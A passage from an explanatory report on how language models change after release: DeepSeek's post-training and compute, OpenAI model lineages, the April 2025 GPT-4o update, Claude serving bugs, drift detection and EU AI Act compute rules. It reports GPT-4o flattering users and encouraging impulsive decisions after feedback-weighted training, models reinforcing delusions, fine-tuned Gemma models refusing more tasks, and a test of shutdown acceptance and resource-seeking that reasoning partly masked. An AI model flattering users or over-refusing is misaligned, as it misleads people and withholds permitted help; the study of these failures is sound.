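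R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek went back to the V3 base to build R1. It used R1-Zero to generate several thousand worked examples, had people and V3 tidy them, and fine-tuned the base on the result. It then trained this model with reinforcement learning and used it to produce about 600,000 correct solutions. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks and fine-tuned the original V3 base on the combined set. A final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning produced R1.

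Most of this extra work changed R1's behaviour rather than its skill at mathematics. Compliance with precise instructions rose from 46.6% for R1-Zero to 83.3% for R1, while the AIME score rose by only two points. Scores fell on some tests, including the science test GPQA Diamond (from 75.8% to 71.5%) and a Chinese mathematics competition (from 88.1% to 78.8%).

The whole process took 147,000 GPU hours, or about $294,000 at rental prices, and R1-Zero accounted for two thirds of it. The total excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model. R1's training probably used less than 5% as many FLOP as V3's, because generating text one token at a time uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does.

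R1 improved much less on software engineering, where Guo and colleagues report no huge improvement over V3. Tests of whole programs take a long time to run, which slows down reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek had done little of it on such tasks.

### Two updates in the spring of 2025

V3-0324 shows how the new methods could improve a model that answers without reasoning at length. Microsoft's *DeepSeek V3 0324* gives DeepSeek's own comparison with the original V3, in which the GPQA score rose from 59.1% to 68.4% and the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, rose from 39.2% to 49.2%. A later DeepSeek report mentions a reinforcement learning technique that the company had used since V3-0324, so the update included at least some reinforcement learning. The unchanged architecture and the three months between releases suggest that DeepSeek kept the V3 base.

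DeepSeek called R1-0528 a "minor version upgrade", according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Upgrades AI Reasoning Model to Rival OpenAI and Google*. The Decoder reports that it scored 68 on Artificial Analysis' intelligence index, compared with 60 for the January version, a gain about as large as the gap between OpenAI's o1 and o3. NVIDIA attributes the improvement to more compute and better algorithms in post-training. R1-0528 still used the V3 base of December 2024, according to Global Neighbours' *DeepSeek Unveils Major Upgrade to Match Rivals Like ChatGPT*, a minor source, but the claim fits everything else known about the update.

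Part of R1-0528's gain came from longer answers. The new version used about 23,000 tokens per question on AIME 2025, compared with 12,000 for the old one, so the comparison does not hold reasoning length fixed. The longer reasoning comes from training, since the weights determine how long the model reasons by default, but it means every answer takes more compute.

### V3.1 and V3.2: how much pre-training makes a new base

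V3.1 is harder to classify. DeepSeek describes its base as V3 with 840 billion tokens of continued pre-training, meant to help the model handle long documents. Of these, 630 billion were at lengths up to 32,000 tokens and 209 billion at lengths up to 128,000. By the standard formula, this training took about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The true figure is higher because the formula leaves out the extra computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text.

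The most accurate description of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is "the V3 base after mid-training". It has the same size and design as V3's base and started from V3's weights, and about 95% of its pre-training compute came from the original run. There is a case for calling it a new base, since DeepSeek published it separately and the added text was almost three times as much as OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-3. But a rule that counted compute from zero for each new base would put V3.1 at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would be absurd for a model that depends on everything V3 had learned.

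DeepSeek also changed V3.1's tokenizer settings, which complicates the use of tokenizers as evidence about closed models. The change seems to affect markers that switch the model's reasoning on and off, rather than how the tokenizer splits ordinary text, so it would not have required the kind of retraining that GPT-4o's new tokenizer did.

V3.1 combined the V3 and R1 product lines, so one set of weights could be used to answer directly or to reason first. Its largest gains were in tasks that use tools. Without reasoning, it scored 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 45.4% for V3-0324, and 31.3% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, up from 13.3%. With reasoning, its mathematics and science scores were close to those of R1-0528. AIME 2025 rose from 87.5% to 88.4%, and GPQA Diamond fell from 81.0% to 80.1%. DeepSeek credits post-training for the gains in tool use,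 which is plausible, but V3.1 also changed the pre-training, which may have contributed.

DeepSeek came closer to separating them with its next model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that the company first changed how the network processes earlier text. Most language models compare each token with every earlier token, which takes a lot of computation in long documents. In the new design, a small component that needs little computation selects 2,048 earlier tokens, and the network compares the current token only with those. To adapt the network, DeepSeek trained the base of V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1, on another 946 billion tokens.

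DeepSeek then gave this base the same post-training as V3.1-Terminus and released it in September 2025 as V3.2-Exp. The additional pre-training, about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, made the model cheaper to run, and DeepSeek cut its API prices by more than half. It did not make the model noticeably more capable, as the two models had similar benchmark scores and user ratings.

The final V3.2, released in December, kept the new design and received much more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had software agents build practice tasks whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as planning a trip within a long list of constraints. It kept only tasks that the model could solve at least once in 100 attempts. The AIME 2025 score rose from 88.4% for V3.1 to 93.1% for V3.2, and the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, rose from 15.9% to 25.1%. DeepSeek puts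 the cost of this post-training at more than 10% of the pre-training cost.

If that share also holds for compute, the post-training took at least 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The update that produced V3.2-Exp used a similar amount but left the model no more capable than its predecessor, so similar amounts of compute can evidently produce very different results. V3's original run, both rounds of continued pre-training and V3.2's post-training add up to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% of the EU's threshold. A year of updates had increased the total by roughly a fifth.

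DeepSeek also made V3.2-Speciale from the same base, training it only on reasoning and penalising long answers less. Speciale scored 30.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 25.1% for the standard model, but used about 35,000 tokens per question, compared with 21,000. It also reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Which OpenAI models grew from GPT-4o

Nobody outside OpenAI can compile a similar record for its models. The best-supported link is between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025. Michelle Pokrass, who worked on GPT-4.1 at OpenAI, said in an interview that the company made the standard-sized version by changing the mid-training and post-training of an older pre-trained model. She did not name the older model, but GPT-4o is the obvious candidate. The smaller mini and nano versions had different starting points.

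Experiments on "subliminal learning" support the idea that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 share a base. Researchers have one model favour a certain animal and write lists of numbers, then train a second model on the lists. The preference tends to pass to the second model only if both started from the same weights. It passed in both directions between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. This does not show that GPT-4.1 shares a base with the original GPT-4o of May 2024, because OpenAI could have changed the base behind the GPT-4o name in the meantime.

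Outsiders rely on weaker clues for the reasoning models. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, written before GPT-5 came out, argues that a reasoning model very probably did not come from a base with a different knowledge cutoff, and that models with similar prices are probably of similar size.

| Model | Likely base | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | An older base, probably GPT-4o's, after new mid-training | Reuse confirmed by an OpenAI employee, identity inferred |
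| o1 | GPT-4o's | Inferred from cutoff and price |
| o3, announced December 2024 | GPT-4o's, possibly a newer version | Inferred, with GPT-4.5's as a less likely alternative |
| o3, released April 2025 | GPT-4.1's | Inferred from cutoff and price |
| GPT-5 | Unknown, probably smaller than GPT-4.5's | Inferred from estimates of compute |

The two entries for o3 are another case of two models sharing a name, as the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles confirmed. The o3 that OpenAI released in April had substantially different scores from the one it announced in December. The December results also took about 100 times as much computation per puzzle.

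The AI Futures Project treats GPT-4.1 as a new base, while Pokrass described an old base with new mid-training. They may be describing the same thing, because the project considers a base effectively new once enough new internet text has been added. V3.1 might also be new by that standard. If GPT-4.1 did start from GPT-4o's base, the April o3 probably did too, but this is an inference that depends on another inference.

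GPT-5's base is the most uncertain. The AI Futures Project expected OpenAI to build GPT-5 on GPT-4.5 or on a new base of similar size. Epoch AI later concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-4.5 cannot be its base, since GPT-5's total would include the compute used to train GPT-4.5. OpenAI might have reused GPT-4o's base, but GPT-5 came out 15 months after GPT-4o, which was long enough to pre-train a replacement. Similar scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5 with reasoning turned off would not show that they share a base, because a developer could aim for the same performance when it trains a cheaper one.

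### Post-training's growing share of compute

The estimate for GPT-5 comes from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. At a ratio of 100 to 1, tripling post-training compute raises total compute by 2%, while tripling pre-training compute raises it by 198%.

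Epoch estimates that the new post-training methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute (a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 10). In its example, a model like GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With better post-training for the same $2 million, $20 million of pre-training would have been enough. The tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

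OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model, but Epoch thinks the company lacked the time. Experiments on a large model are slow and expensive, good practice problems take time to make, and Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at coding. Giving a smaller model as much post-training as OpenAI could manage was quicker. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final training took less.

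This shift can't continue for long at the same pace. Epoch cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and scaling post-training further would then take as much additional compute as scaling pre-training. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

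DeepSeek's post-training also grew, though on a smaller scale, from about 5% of pre-training for R1 to more than 10% for V3.2. The AI Futures Project put R1's share at around 20%, which does not fit DeepSeek's published costs, and guessed that OpenAI would devote between 20% and 90% of GPT-5's compute to post-training. Heim and Koessler had argued in 2024 for leaving post-training out of compute thresholds, partly because it usually added about 1%. V3.2 is still within the 14% they found in extreme cases, but post-training on this scale had changed from an exception to a deliberate strategy.

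Measuring the share is also difficult. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in mathematics, programming and four other fields, then used their answers to train the model it released. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the specialists' training in V3.2's total. Epoch raises the same problem for small models trained on text generated by much larger ones.

### New ability or more reliable ability

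Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or mainly makes it more consistent at solving problems it could already solve sometimes. They often test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem, and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k.

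Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% but lowers it on B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 99.4% chance of solving B, while the trained model solves only A.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found that the models they tested did better after reinforcement learning when given one attempt or a few, but that the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. They concluded that the training had made the models more efficient at finding solutions without extending what they could solve. Qi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with their one-billion-parameter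 model.

Guo and colleagues partly agree in their account of DeepSeek's R1. They suggest that pre-training on mathematics and code had enabled V3 to produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. Comparing answers within groups works this way, and DeepSeek's decision to discard tasks that V3.2 never solved in 100 attempts follows from the same reasoning.

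But a model's chance of solving a problem changes during training. Practice on easier problems may raise the probability of solving a harder one from almost nothing to 2%, and the model can then learn from the harder problem directly. Short training runs might end before this happens. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and periodically replaced the reference copy, as DeepSeek had done. The trained model solved some problems that its base failed however many attempts it had. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability, at least in tasks where the base is weak.

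Very large values of *k* can also overstate the base model's ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Solving a problem once in 256 attempts is therefore weak evidence that the model can work out the answer. Programming problems with thorough tests are harder to pass by luck.

DeepSeek reports only single-attempt and majority-vote scores for R1-Zero, so the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is compatible with either view. Both effects probably occur, in a balance that depends on the base model, the problems and the length of training.

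For many uses, it matters less than it seems whether an update adds a new skill or makes a latent one dependable. An agent that must complete 50 steps, each with a 90% chance of success, will finish the task 0.5% of the time. Raising the chance at each step to 99% lets it finish 61% of the time. Someone who can easily check every result could get a similar benefit by retrying with the model from before the update, but most users can't. A safety test that gives a model many attempts would also detect a latent skill before an update made it dependable.

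### Abilities lost in post-training

Post-training can also make a model worse at things the developer did not mean to change. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured such losses in seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each model on legal or medical material and compared it with the original on 28 benchmarks. The benchmarks covered what the model can do when well prompted, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. These categories roughly separate capability drift from behaviour change.

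Supervised fine-tuning did the most damage. In one controlled comparison, it reduced scores by an average of 12.7%, compared with less than 3% for direct preference optimisation. After fine-tuning on legal data, the Llama models lost up to 29.4% of their performance in other languages, and the Gemma models became far more likely to refuse tasks that lacked some detail. Preference training afterwards repaired part of the damage. For instance, the Llama models' loss in instruction-following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%.

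Common benchmarks can miss these losses. After legal training, one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model improved slightly on a broad knowledge test and on following instructions, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. Larger models did not consistently lose less, and replacing the legal data with general data did not reliably help. Limiting how much the weights could change reduced the losses, but the models then learned less law.

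These results apply most directly to companies that adapt someone else's finished model. A developer updating its own model can mix in older training data, test more widely and discard a bad version. Thede and colleagues also tried the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek uses, but only on medium-sized models and legal tasks. The average loss was about as small as with preference training, although some models became noticeably worse at following formats and procedures. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, tool use and human preferences in a single stage to prevent later training from undoing what the model learned earlier.

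## 2025: unannounced changes and the GPT-4o sycophancy update

Outsiders could follow DeepSeek's updates because the company published the weights, but ChatGPT's users had only short notes about changes to the model they were using. In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI made five major updates to the version in ChatGPT, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). All of them kept the name GPT-4o. OpenAI released a further update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it had made the model too sycophantic.

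### Updates under the GPT-4o name

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* reveal very little about some updates. In the August 2024 entry, OpenAI reported that users tended to prefer the new version, but that it was still working out how to measure and describe such differences. The January 2025 entry is more detailed and describes a model that was better at mathematics, science and code, used more emojis, and had a training cutoff of June 2024 instead of November 2023.

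OpenAI has confirmed that each major update involved new post-training, but not that all the versions share a base model. The new cutoff makes a shared base less likely because, as with GPT-4 Turbo, a later cutoff suggests further pre-training or a new base. If so, the updated base is also a likely starting point for GPT-4.1, released in April.

On 27 March, OpenAI announced another update on X, promising better coding, closer attention to detailed instructions and, this time, fewer emojis. According to the release notes, the model's code also compiled and ran more consistently, but the notes include no scores. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that the new version had risen to second place on LM Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5. LM Arena ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer, so the result is stronger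 evidence that people liked the answers than that the coding had improved.

Developers could use the ChatGPT version through an alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, at $5 per million input tokens, twice the price of the regular GPT-4o. Willison considered the alias risky to build software on because it tended to change without warning. OpenAI planned to add the March improvements to a dated model within weeks.

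### The April update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the next update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. In its notes, OpenAI mentioned better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

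The sycophancy probably came from how OpenAI scored answers during reinforcement learning. The company combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights determine what the model learns. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

An invented example shows how this can change a model's behaviour. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With the main signal alone, training favours the frank answer. If feedback receives 40% of the weight, the totals become

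frank: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Training now favours the flattering answer, even though the frank one still scores higher on the main signal.

OpenAI believes something like this happened, because its main signal had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and said changes involving memory and fresher data may also have contributed. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports that OpenAI tested its explanation by retraining the model without the new signal, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

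In OpenAI's pre-release checks, the update generally scored well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive reaction from users.

The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured ratings, preferences and usage. These are close to the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI had just added to the training, so a model trained on that signal should do well in the trial.

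By Sunday OpenAI had realized that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A user who asked the same question on Saturday, early on Monday and on Wednesday could have received answers from three different configurations, all called GPT-4o. OpenAI published no scores for the promised gains in science and mathematics, so it is unclear whether users lost any capability when it withdrew the update.

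OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (making things up) could block a release, even if the trial results looked good. The company also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It said it would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

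OpenAI did not fully keep the last promise. In June 2025, it withdrew a new snapshot of its o4-mini model after less than a week, because automated monitoring had flagged more content as potentially harmful. The release notes have an entry for the withdrawal but none for the update itself. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT and accidentally lowered the "Extended" setting too. It disclosed both changes on 4 February, 25 days after making them.

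### Worse answers from unchanged weights

The change to GPT-5.2's thinking time required no retraining, and many complaints about declining models may have similar causes. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that in August 2025 many programmers said Claude's code had got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of limiting its models or secretly replacing them. Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models. Its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), confirms that bugs had made answers worse, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives details from Anthropic's later technical report.

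Complaints returned in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three more causes, none of which involved new weights:

| Dates | Affected models or product | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to servers meant for longer contexts | Worse answers, with 16% of requests affected in the worst hour |
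| 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | A wrong setting on some servers | Corrupted text |
| Late August to mid-September 2025 | Haiku 3.5, Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | A fault in choosing the next token | Poorer word choices |
| 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code | Lower default thinking effort | Less intelligent answers, according to users |
| 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Claude Code | A bug that deleted earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition |
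| 16 to 20 April 2026 | Claude Code | A system prompt that limited answer length | A 3% drop on one test |

The token fault shows how unchanged weights can produce worse text. The network gives every possible next token a probability, then the serving software shortlists the most likely ones and picks from the list. Anthropic's software made the shortlist with a fast, approximate method that sometimes left out the most likely token. This explanation comes from an unofficial copy of the technical report, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

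The text that Willison reproduces in *Anthropic* (2025) helps explain why Anthropic took so long to find the routing fault, which at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Even if every affected answer had been wrong, a benchmark score would have fallen by less than one point, too little to detect on a test of 500 questions. But once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next messages usually went there too, so some people received a string of poor answers while the average barely changed. According to the same text, Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

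Anthropic denies that it ever reduces quality on purpose to cope with demand. Outsiders can test whether a model's answers have changed, but they can't inspect Anthropic's servers, so they have to rely on its account of the causes.

### How to detect a change from outside

The basic method for detecting an unannounced change is to send the same prompts on two dates and check whether the answers differ more than they do between repeat runs of one version. Chen and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5.

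Suppose a model refuses a borderline request in 60 of 100 runs one morning in March, and in 64 of another 100 that afternoon. This difference of four points is probably noise. In May, the model refuses in only 40 of 100 runs. If its true refusal rate were still 60%, the difference between two batches of 100 would have a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.069,

or about seven points. An unchanged model would produce a difference of more than 14 points only about one time in 20, so the fall of 20 points since the first batch is good evidence of a change. A fall of eight points would not be, unless the tester ran more trials. With 400 runs per batch, the limit drops to about seven points.

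A tester who checks 20 prompts separately should expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Spreading the repeat runs over several days also helps. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so two batches may differ because they reached different machines.

Counting refusals discards most of the information in a long answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method that compares the full text. It measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token. It then calculates

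distance = average similarity within batch 1 + average similarity within batch 2 − 2 × average similarity between the batches.

If two answers from the first batch match at 12 positions on average, two from the second match at 10, and one from each match at 8, the distance is 12 + 10 − 2 × 8 = 6. Two batches from the same model should have a distance near zero. To check whether 6 is unusually large, the tester can repeatedly pool all the answers, split them randomly into two new batches, and recalculate the distance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of at least 6, the original batches probably came from different distributions.

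Gao and colleagues tried this on open models they had altered by storing the weights less precisely or by adding a hidden watermark to the text. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. An update intended to improve one skill may therefore detectably change unrelated answers.

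They then checked commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 versions, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar.

A closed model's weights aren't published, so a tester has to compare its current answers with ones collected earlier. Someone who starts collecting only after noticing a problem has no answers from before the change. Detecting a change also doesn't show whether the developer retrained the model, changed its system prompt or altered how it runs, or whether the model became more or less capable.

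### One alias, two months apart

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, applied the two-date comparison to the kind of problem behaviour seen in GPT-4o. Each conversation began with one of 14 messages about conspiracies, delusions or pseudoscience, and another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. Two research assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

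Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 twice through the same API alias, two months apart. According to Kaplan's summary, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour reversed. An update behind the alias is the most likely explanation. In October 2025, for instance, OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. But the researchers reached the alias through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many developers' models, so there is some possibility that the change happened elsewhere. The two graders also agreed only moderately about individual behaviours, with a correlation of 0.41.

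The same study found large differences between the API and ChatGPT. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT. It also suggested outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. For GPT-5 the gap in harmful behaviour was smaller, with more of it in ChatGPT. OpenAI offers these aliases so that developers can evaluate the models used in ChatGPT, but API tests evidently don't show how the product behaves. API tests would also have missed the 2026 decline in Claude Code, which did not affect Anthropic's API.

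### A disputed change to a dated snapshot

An unannounced change to a dated snapshot would be more serious, because OpenAI had promised in 2023 not to alter these snapshots in ways that affect their output. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, infers that this happened to gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between May and June 2026. In the experiment, one model answered questions using different prompting strategies, GPT-4o judged the answers, and the winning strategies became more likely to be used again. Liu measured how much practice on one type of task changed the strategies favoured on another. The effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June.

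The difference is far too large to be chance, but a fault in the experiment is a more likely explanation than an update. An updated GPT-4o would probably have judged differently but still produced some variation between runs. Eight results of exactly zero look more like the result of a fault that stopped GPT-4o's judgements from reaching the experiment, so that no strategy ever became more likely than another. In a related test, Liu excluded GPT-4o results in which both the accuracy and the variation between strategies were zero, and called them a data artifact.

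Another possible cause is api2d, the proxy that handled both batches, which could have returned errors or substituted another model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found discrepancies between unofficial resellers and official services. For example, one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini gave detectably different answers from the official versions on mathematics and science questions.

On 27 June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same snapshot through a different gateway, and the effect returned at about its May strength. If OpenAI had updated the snapshot, it would have had to reverse the update within weeks. The paper calls this run a test of the official API in one place but states elsewhere that no such test took place. The paper therefore provides little evidence that OpenAI changed the snapshot.

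### How small a change can a test detect?

Kaplan objects that none of the studies of deployed models, including that of Kirgis and colleagues, states the smallest change it could have detected. His own instrument, published in October 2026, measures a model's tendencies with questions such as whether it would accept being shut down. It has 30 questions on each of two topics, in six wordings each, plus 35 harmful requests. The smallest change it should detect 80% of the time is

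minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. Halving the minimum detectable difference requires four times as many questions.

At its most sensitive, the instrument could detect a change of about three percentage points in how often a model declined to seek extra resources or influence. For models that answered without reasoning first, the smallest detectable change on that topic was 6.5 to 11 points. For harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so even a substantial loss of safeguards could go unnoticed. Readings of one unchanged model also varied by up to three points between servers, as much as the smallest detectable change.

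These figures come from two small open models that Kaplan altered deliberately, not from a company's updates. In one case he fine-tuned a model on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it scored about one point lower on declining extra resources or influence than a copy trained on good advice, a difference well within the noise. With reasoning turned off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, so a test at the default setting could miss a change that appears only when a customer turns reasoning off.

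## July 2025: the EU treats later versions as the same model

On 18 July 2025, two weeks before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, the European Commission set out how the Act applies to updated models. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count everything a model's developer later builds from the same large pre-training run as the same model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission alone enforces these duties, and it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

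The Commission's initial position, set out in an April 2025 working paper, was that a developer's own modifications could create a new model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick.

### One lifecycle from pre-training onwards

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pre-training run. Any later development by the developer, or by someone acting on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle, whether before or after release and whatever the product is called. Under this rule, the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are one model if they share a base, which is likely but unconfirmed. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are also one model if OpenAI built GPT-4.1 on GPT-4o's base.

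The Commission chose a broad definition because current development methods leave no clear boundary between one model and the next. Developers merge the weights of several versions, store weights at lower numerical precision, and use distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another.

Developers therefore still have duties after release. They must keep their technical documentation up to date and keep applying a copyright policy. If a model is in the systemic-risk class, its developer must also assess and reduce its risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". Releasing a much stronger version looks like such a decision, but the Commission gave no examples of these decisions and did not say how large an update must be to require new tests. It left specific measures to the Code of Practice, a voluntary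 guide to compliance.

The Commission also set no threshold for how much further pre-training would start a new lifecycle. It would probably consider DeepSeek's V3.1 a later stage of V3, because the extra pre-training started from V3's weights and added little to the compute used to train V3. Small models distilled from large ones are harder to classify. A distilled model with its own large pre-training run would seem to have its own lifecycle, but the Commission mentions distillation as one of its reasons for defining a model broadly.

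### What counts towards the threshold

As a general rule, a developer must count all the compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The European Commission gives examples of what to include and what to leave out:

| Use of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that directly changes the weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer discards | Yes |
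| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model whose outputs a distilled model learns from | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Evaluations, red-teaming and exploratory research | No |

Discarded data can add a lot. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 5 trillion tokens uses

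2 × 100 billion × 5 trillion = 10^24 FLOP,

a tenth of the EU's threshold. If the developer trains on only the best tenth of that text, the full 10^24 still counts.

The Commission does not name reinforcement learning, but the adjustments to the weights clearly count, and the model's own attempts probably count as private synthetic data. Heim and Koessler recommended the opposite in 2024.

The rule on reused weights prevents a developer from restarting the compute count by calling an updated base model new. V3.1's total therefore includes V3's original training. The rule on parent models is more lenient. DeepSeek trained V3.2 partly on answers from specialist models. Under the guidelines, it would have to count the compute that produced any unpublished answers, but not the compute that trained the specialists. A developer could go further and train a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, never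 release it, and use it to teach a small model whose own total stays below 10^25 FLOP.

Developers may choose how to estimate compute. They can use the formula 6 × P × D, or work from the hardware, which suits reinforcement learning better:

C = N × L × H × U,

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the running time in seconds, *H* each chip's peak speed and *U* the share of that speed in use. For example, 1,000 chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running for ten days at 40% of that speed, perform about 3.4 × 10^23 operations.

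The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. Most updates add less compute than this margin. A model with an estimated total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. A developer is not allowed to subtract 30% from the figure it believes is correct, but outsiders would struggle to prove that it had.

### Updates that push a model over the threshold

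A developer has to estimate a model's total compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is lower, the developer has to keep monitoring the model's actual and expected compute throughout its lifecycle, and notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will.

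Suppose a developer trains and releases a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then makes three updates of 10^24 each:

| Version | Total compute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 8 × 10^24 | Below the threshold |
| First update | 9 × 10^24 | Below the threshold |
| Second update | 1.0 × 10^25 | At the threshold but not above it |
| Third update | 1.1 × 10^25 | Presumed to pose systemic risk |

The third update is no larger than the others, but it takes the model's total training compute past 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has the full set of systemic-risk duties, unless it can persuade the Commission to exempt the model. If the developer planned all three updates from the start, it should have notified the Commission before pre-training. If it decided on the third one later, the two-week notification period would normally begin when it set aside the compute. The notification must give the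 total compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate.

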